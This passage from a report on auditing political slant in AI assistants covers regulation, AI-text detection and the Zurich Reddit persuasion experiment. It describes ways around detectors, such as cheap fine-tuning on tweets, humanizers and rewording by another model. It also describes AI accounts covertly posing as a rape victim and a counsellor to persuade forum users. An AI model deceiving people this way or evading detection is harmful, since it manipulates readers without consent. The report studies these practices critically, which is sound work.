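An auditor can look for this kind of influence by saving every link an assistant cites, along with the question and the date. The auditor can then group the links by website and look for sites that are new, cover only one candidate or share an owner. The auditor can also check the list against databases of known propaganda outlets and compare it with the links a search engine returns for the same question.

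For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the company NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies and asked six chatbots two questions about each. One question was neutral. The other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. AI answers cited state-linked media about as often as search engines linked to them, so AI had not made this problem much worse.

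Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to correct a false story. Those sources may have caused the failures, but some false stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would make Claude more likely to cite state-aligned sources and also make the story harder to refute. A researcher could test whether the sources were the cause by asking the same questions with the state-aligned pages removed from the search results.

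Citation logs also omit some of the sources that influence an assistant's answers. An assistant can use a page without citing it, and NPR mentions research that found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Text used to train a model leaves no citation. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls much of the Chinese-language media. An auditor can find this kind of bias by comparing answers in different languages, but not by checking links.

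### Forms of access

How far an auditor can trace a slant depends on what the provider allows them to see.

| Access | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the public product | What the assistant tells a test user | Hidden layers, slow to collect |
| API | How the model responds to controlled changes | May differ from the product |
| Conversations donated by users | What people really ask and are told | Donors may not be typical |
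| Analysis by the provider | Patterns across a very large number of real conversations | Outsiders can't check the raw data |
| Regulators' powers | Internal documents and possibly code | Only for purposes the law allows |

The public product is the most relevant thing to test, but automating the tests is awkward. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers, so collecting 1,500 answers takes 30 hours. They also warn that providers' terms of service may prohibit automated browsing, even for research. That risk is an obstacle for a university or newspaper that wants to repeat an audit every week.

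Donated conversations contain users' own wording and reflect what the assistant remembered about them. They can't show what the assistant would have told someone else. An auditor could ask the same questions as a user with different politics, but might not be able to recreate the assistant's memory.

Anthropic's figures on political use come from its own analysis of conversations. This analysis covers far more conversations than volunteers could donate, and publishing only totals protects privacy. However, Anthropic chooses both the questions and what to publish. The figures would be more convincing if outside researchers wrote the questions in advance and Anthropic had to publish the results whatever they were.

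Researchers can also run their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did. This is the best way to study how a hidden prompt affects people, because the researchers know every instruction and can see every conversation, but they can't use it to find out whether ChatGPT has a hidden prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue that auditors need a way to examine the layers between the model and the answer, such as search, personalisation and the routing of questions to different models. A provider could offer this without handing over its code, for instance by letting approved researchers switch off one layer at a time. The results would fill in the table in the housing example.

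### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not require models to be politically neutral. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 for models released after the rules took effect in August 2025, and can enforce them for older models from August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an announcement from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

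Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No outside auditor has this kind of access. But the Commission can conduct an evaluation only to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations or to investigate a systemic risk, so a mild leftward tilt would probably not justify one.

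Deliberate mass persuasion is a stronger case. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must analyse, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and similar weapons. The European Commission says the code is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the Act. It also says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

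Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). This does little about slant, because people who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI.

### The American procurement rule

The US rule on political neutrality in AI covers only AI that the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order set two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by White House budget director Russell Vought, explains how agencies should apply them. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

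The word "intentionally" makes the cause of a slant legally important. Instructions like the ones given to Grok could break the rule, while a tilt that a model picked up from its training text might not. An audit of answers can't distinguish between these causes. The system prompt would be much better evidence, but agencies don't have to request it. They must ask for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also request system prompts and the results of political bias tests if they decide they need more information.

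Contracts must let an agency cancel if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought's memo mentions paired-prompt tests like Anthropic's but sets no limit on how slanted a model may be. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the rule in May.

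### The letter from Congress and the companies' commitments

On 13 May 2026, US Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X. In the letter, published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), they asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about candidates for federal office, and whether they would publish the methods and findings before November. They also asked how the companies choose sources and how quickly they correct errors about candidates. The letter doesn't oblige the companies to reply.

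In their last question, Lawler and Gottheimer asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign websites. They had complained that chatbots' answers reflect whichever side floods the internet most, yet this promise would protect one of the channels that campaigns use to flood it. It would also benefit members of Congress, who have campaign websites themselves.

The companies' own election plans focus on voting procedures. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gets registration and polling-place data from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI does not accept political advertisements and prohibits campaigns from using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. It also promises to keep testing for political bias, but its plan does not provide for outside auditors.

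*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared AI companies' plans in June. Anthropic directed users to Democracy Works and described how it trains and tests Claude for even-handedness. Google's election page didn't discuss bias. Meta's plan had no safeguards specific to its assistant, Microsoft had apparently not updated its commitments from 2024, and xAI had no clear election policy.

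These commitments should reduce errors about where and when to vote, which are easy to check against official records. They would have done little about the Kalamazoo Beacon, because official records don't show which candidates care about affordability.

### When oversight becomes pressure

A government that reviews AI for bias has an interest in the result. The American order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", responded to concerns that AI models could undermine Republican and conservative causes, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The rule's wording applies equally to a conservative slant. But officials of the governing party decide whether a company has broken it, and a company that fears losing contracts may shift its answers toward that party without being asked.

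Bernard similarly argues that AI companies have reason to expect that any election measure, however neutral, could anger somebody powerful. After Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made a politically neutral donation for election administration in 2020, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with jail.

Without any review, the companies would make the same decisions themselves, and they have their own political and commercial interests. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argues that no chatbot can give answers both American parties accept as neutral, and predicts that companies will build partisan chatbots for partisan customers.

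The risk that officials will pressure companies depends on what the rules allow them to do. A rule that requires companies to publish their system prompts and test results lets anyone, including the opposition, judge the answers. Vought's memo instead lets officials cancel a contract over an answer, which makes their own judgment decisive, and the documents it requires go to the agency, not the public.

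Auditors could look for signs of pressure by comparing a model's answers before and after a government complaint. A shift toward the governing party would be suspicious, but developers change so much between releases that the shift would prove little without internal records of who asked for it.

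## Detecting machine-written text in public debate

People who never ask an assistant about politics still read AI-written text in posts, comments and newspaper articles. An auditor who tests an assistant knows where each answer came from, but usually can't tell who or what wrote a post on X, even by reading it closely. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people to sort tweets on controversial topics into human-written and AI-written. The participants were right 61 percent of the time when the AI tweets came from the ordinary GPT-4o, and 54 percent of the time when the researchers had trained it further on real tweets, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

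People can learn to detect AI-generated text more accurately. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts. Participants improved if they were told after each pair whether they were right. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, so a reader's certainty that a bot wrote something is poor evidence that it did.

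### How detection works

Many detectors are classifiers. A developer collects texts by people and by models, labels them, and trains a program to tell them apart. The program gives each new text a score, and the user chooses how high a score must be for the text to be flagged as AI. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags less human text but misses more AI text.

Other detectors use the fact that language models tend to choose likely words. The detector runs a text through a language model and checks how well the model would have predicted each word. The usual measure is perplexity:

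perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1/5 it is 5. Low perplexity suggests machine text, although some human writing, such as a legal notice, is also easy to predict. The method works best with the model that wrote the text, which outsiders seldom have.

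Punctuation and phrasing are cruder signs of machine-written text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that em dashes were about twice as common on recently published web pages in 2026 as in 2023. The "it's not just X, it's Y" construction was nearly three times as common, but still appeared only about twice per 10,000 words. Such counts can show a trend across thousands of pages but are almost useless for judging a single post.

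A provider can also watermark its text. In one design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, then makes the model more likely to choose a word from the "green" half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so it would almost never contain 140. A 20-word post with the same proportion has 14 green words, which is weak evidence of a watermark because it is less than two standard deviations above the expected 10. Watermarks also identify only text from providers that use them. A campaign can run an open model without a watermark, or have another model reword the text.

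Investigators can also look at the accounts that post the text. Dawkins and colleagues recommend analyzing the text together with details such as how often an account posts and whether it coordinates with others. This is especially useful against astroturfing, which means faking a popular movement, because the posts may be true even when the apparent level of support is false. But people can run coordinated accounts by hand, so evidence of coordination doesn't show that AI wrote the posts.

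### Error rates

The best detectors make very few mistakes on ordinary passages of a few hundred words. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 500-word passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a short prompt or by imitating an author's style from five sample passages.

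| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

A detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6 percent, which would mean thousands of false accusations on a platform with a million human posts. Most of the imitations that went undetected were scientific. For blog posts, the closest of the three genres to political commentary, Pangram missed 4 percent of imitations and Originality.ai missed 19 percent.

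Shorter texts are harder to classify. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included passages of under 50 words, the length of many social media posts, in its tests of AI-text detectors. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the human-written passages in any genre and missed few of the AI-written ones. GPTZero missed up to 20 percent of AI-written restaurant reviews, depending on which model wrote them. Both detectors did worst on short news passages by Claude Opus 4, where Pangram missed 22 percent and GPTZero 44 percent, but those figures appear to come from only nine passages.

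Detection can fail if someone first trains the model on real tweets. Dawkins and colleagues trained models on up to 2,000 of them, then had the models write about topics such as abortion and Brexit. The training cost between 3 cents and $26 per model, which a campaign could easily afford. On a balanced mix of human and GPT-4o tweets, it reduced GPTZero's accuracy from 94.5 percent to 49.4 percent, no better than chance. A classifier trained on tweets from the same model reached only 72 percent. The researchers did not test Pangram, and detectors have improved since.

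Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only edited. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Such a flag is an error when a student has only had the grammar corrected, but it may not be one in a study of public debate, because AI editing can change the opinion a post expresses, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

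In the same study, the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas tried a humanizer called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. How well a humanizer works evidently depends on the tool, the detector and the kind of text.

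### Estimating the share of AI text

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one author can still help to estimate how much of a collection is AI text, because researchers can correct for its errors. The flagged texts consist of the AI texts it caught and the human texts it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

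true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 6 percent of the comments on a newspaper's website, and it catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. The true share of AI comments is then (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 5.6 percent. Out of 1,000 comments, about 56 are AI-generated, and the detector flags about 51 of them. It also flags about 9 of the 944 human comments. If the newspaper deleted every flagged comment, about one in six of the deleted comments would be human.

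The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when AI text is rare. If that rate were 4.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the true share would be 1.8 percent, and about three quarters of the flagged comments would be written by humans.

A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher on real web pages than on a benchmark. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of the detector Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test collection, then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. Old texts from the source being studied are therefore a much better guide to the false-positive rate than a developer's benchmark. The detection rate is harder to check, because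 nobody has a labelled sample of the AI text that people actually publish.

After correcting for false positives and missed AI text, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English pages, the figure was 33 percent. Bestvater and colleagues had flagged 10 percent of English pages a month earlier, using the same detector and web archive. Their threshold was stricter and flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's description of the method. The same correction would raise their 10 percent to 33 only if the detector caught about 28 percent of AI text at that threshold. That could be the case if much of the text is lightly edited, but the teams also selected and cleaned the pages differently. Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated are therefore hard to interpret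 without knowing the detection threshold, the error correction, and how the pages were selected and cleaned.

### News, opinion pages and social media

Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, so newspapers are a better place to look for AI-generated text in public debate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. It was higher for weather and technology than for war (4.3 percent) and crime (5.2 percent).

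At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 percent of news articles from the same period. Some of the flagged pieces carried the bylines of US senators and governors. Jabarian and Imas measured a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent for Pangram on news. At that rate, about one in nine of the flagged news articles would be human-written, compared with one in sixty of the opinion pieces, so detector error can't explain the gap. Most of the flagged opinion pieces in the full collection, which goes back to 2022, mixed human and AI text, and a senator who has a chatbot polish an article presumably still agrees with it.

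Some of the researchers work for Pangram's developer, which has an interest in the results. As a check, the team ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had not. GPTZero's results matched Pangram's for 78 percent of the flagged articles and 98 percent of the others. The researchers also read 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI.

Estimates of how much social media text is machine-written vary widely by platform and date. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that models wrote about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. That period starts ten months before ChatGPT's release, so today's share is probably higher. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 estimate of more than 40 percent for long LinkedIn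 posts. The share is probably lower in political discussion on LinkedIn than among long posts overall, because the paper also found that the people who used AI most wrote about politics in only 1.6 percent of their posts, compared with 5.9 percent for those who used it least.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

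The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts and a model selected the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

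The accounts invented identities despite that check. Besides those posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, one posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The research team writes that no forum user ever raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. Posting frequency would have been little help in detecting it, since the 13 accounts made 1,061 posts over four months, less than one a day each. The experiment came to light because the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. These dates come from *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments.

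Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent. Because the researchers assigned the reply types at random, the results are fair evidence that personal details added little and that imitating the forum's past successes made replies less persuasive. The groups were small, though, so the researchers could have missed a difference of several percentage points between personalised and generic replies.

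The most publicized claim, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, is much weaker. It compares the AI replies with ordinary human replies, which earned deltas 3 percent of the time, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human replies. The AI answered only posts that required no knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, and people who delete their posts may differ from those who keep them. A human commenter may write a reply in a minute, while each AI reply was the best of 16 and could include a made-up life story. A delta can also mark a small change of mind, and nobody asked the posters later whether the change had lasted. The deltas still show that the AI replies changed some people's minds.

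The main ethical objection is that the forum's users never agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The team replied that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. But the researchers could have asked the moderators beforehand, as others had done. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had damaged the forum itself, because its users can no longer trust that they are debating with people. A Swiss data-protection official also told SWI swissinfo.ch that the profiling may have broken the law.

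The university first issued the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers themselves decided not to publish and that the ethics committee plans stricter reviews.

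### From authorship to influence

AI companies can detect some covert campaigns because the people running them use the companies' models to write the posts. The five operations in OpenAI's first report had hardly spread, which is some evidence that producing text is easier than finding readers. But clumsy operations are probably easier to catch than skilful ones. The forum's users did not notice the Zurich accounts, which collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

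Detector results and account counts don't measure how many people read a text. Suppose that four fifths of newspaper articles come from small papers and one fifth from large ones, and that an article in a large paper has ten times as many readers as one in a small paper. At the rates Russell and colleagues found, AI text would make up about 7.8 percent of the articles but only 3.9 percent of what people read.

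Engagement is closer to influence but doesn't measure it directly. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same LinkedIn author and found that a post scoring 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of AI use got 1.5 percent more reactions and comments. Most of the difference was associated with other features of the posts, especially their length. A comment may come from someone who disagrees, and readers who change their minds may not react or comment.

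To measure influence, researchers need to know who saw the text and what those people thought before and after. Velez and colleagues had both for the users of their own assistant, whom they assigned to groups at random. A social media platform could do something similar by hiding political posts flagged as AI-written from a random half of consenting users for a few months and surveying everyone. It would need a third group for whom it hid equally many human posts on the same subjects. Otherwise, any difference in opinion could come from seeing less politics. The detector would also flag some human posts and miss some AI posts, which would blur the comparison, so the platform would first have to measure the detector's error rates on posts from its own site.
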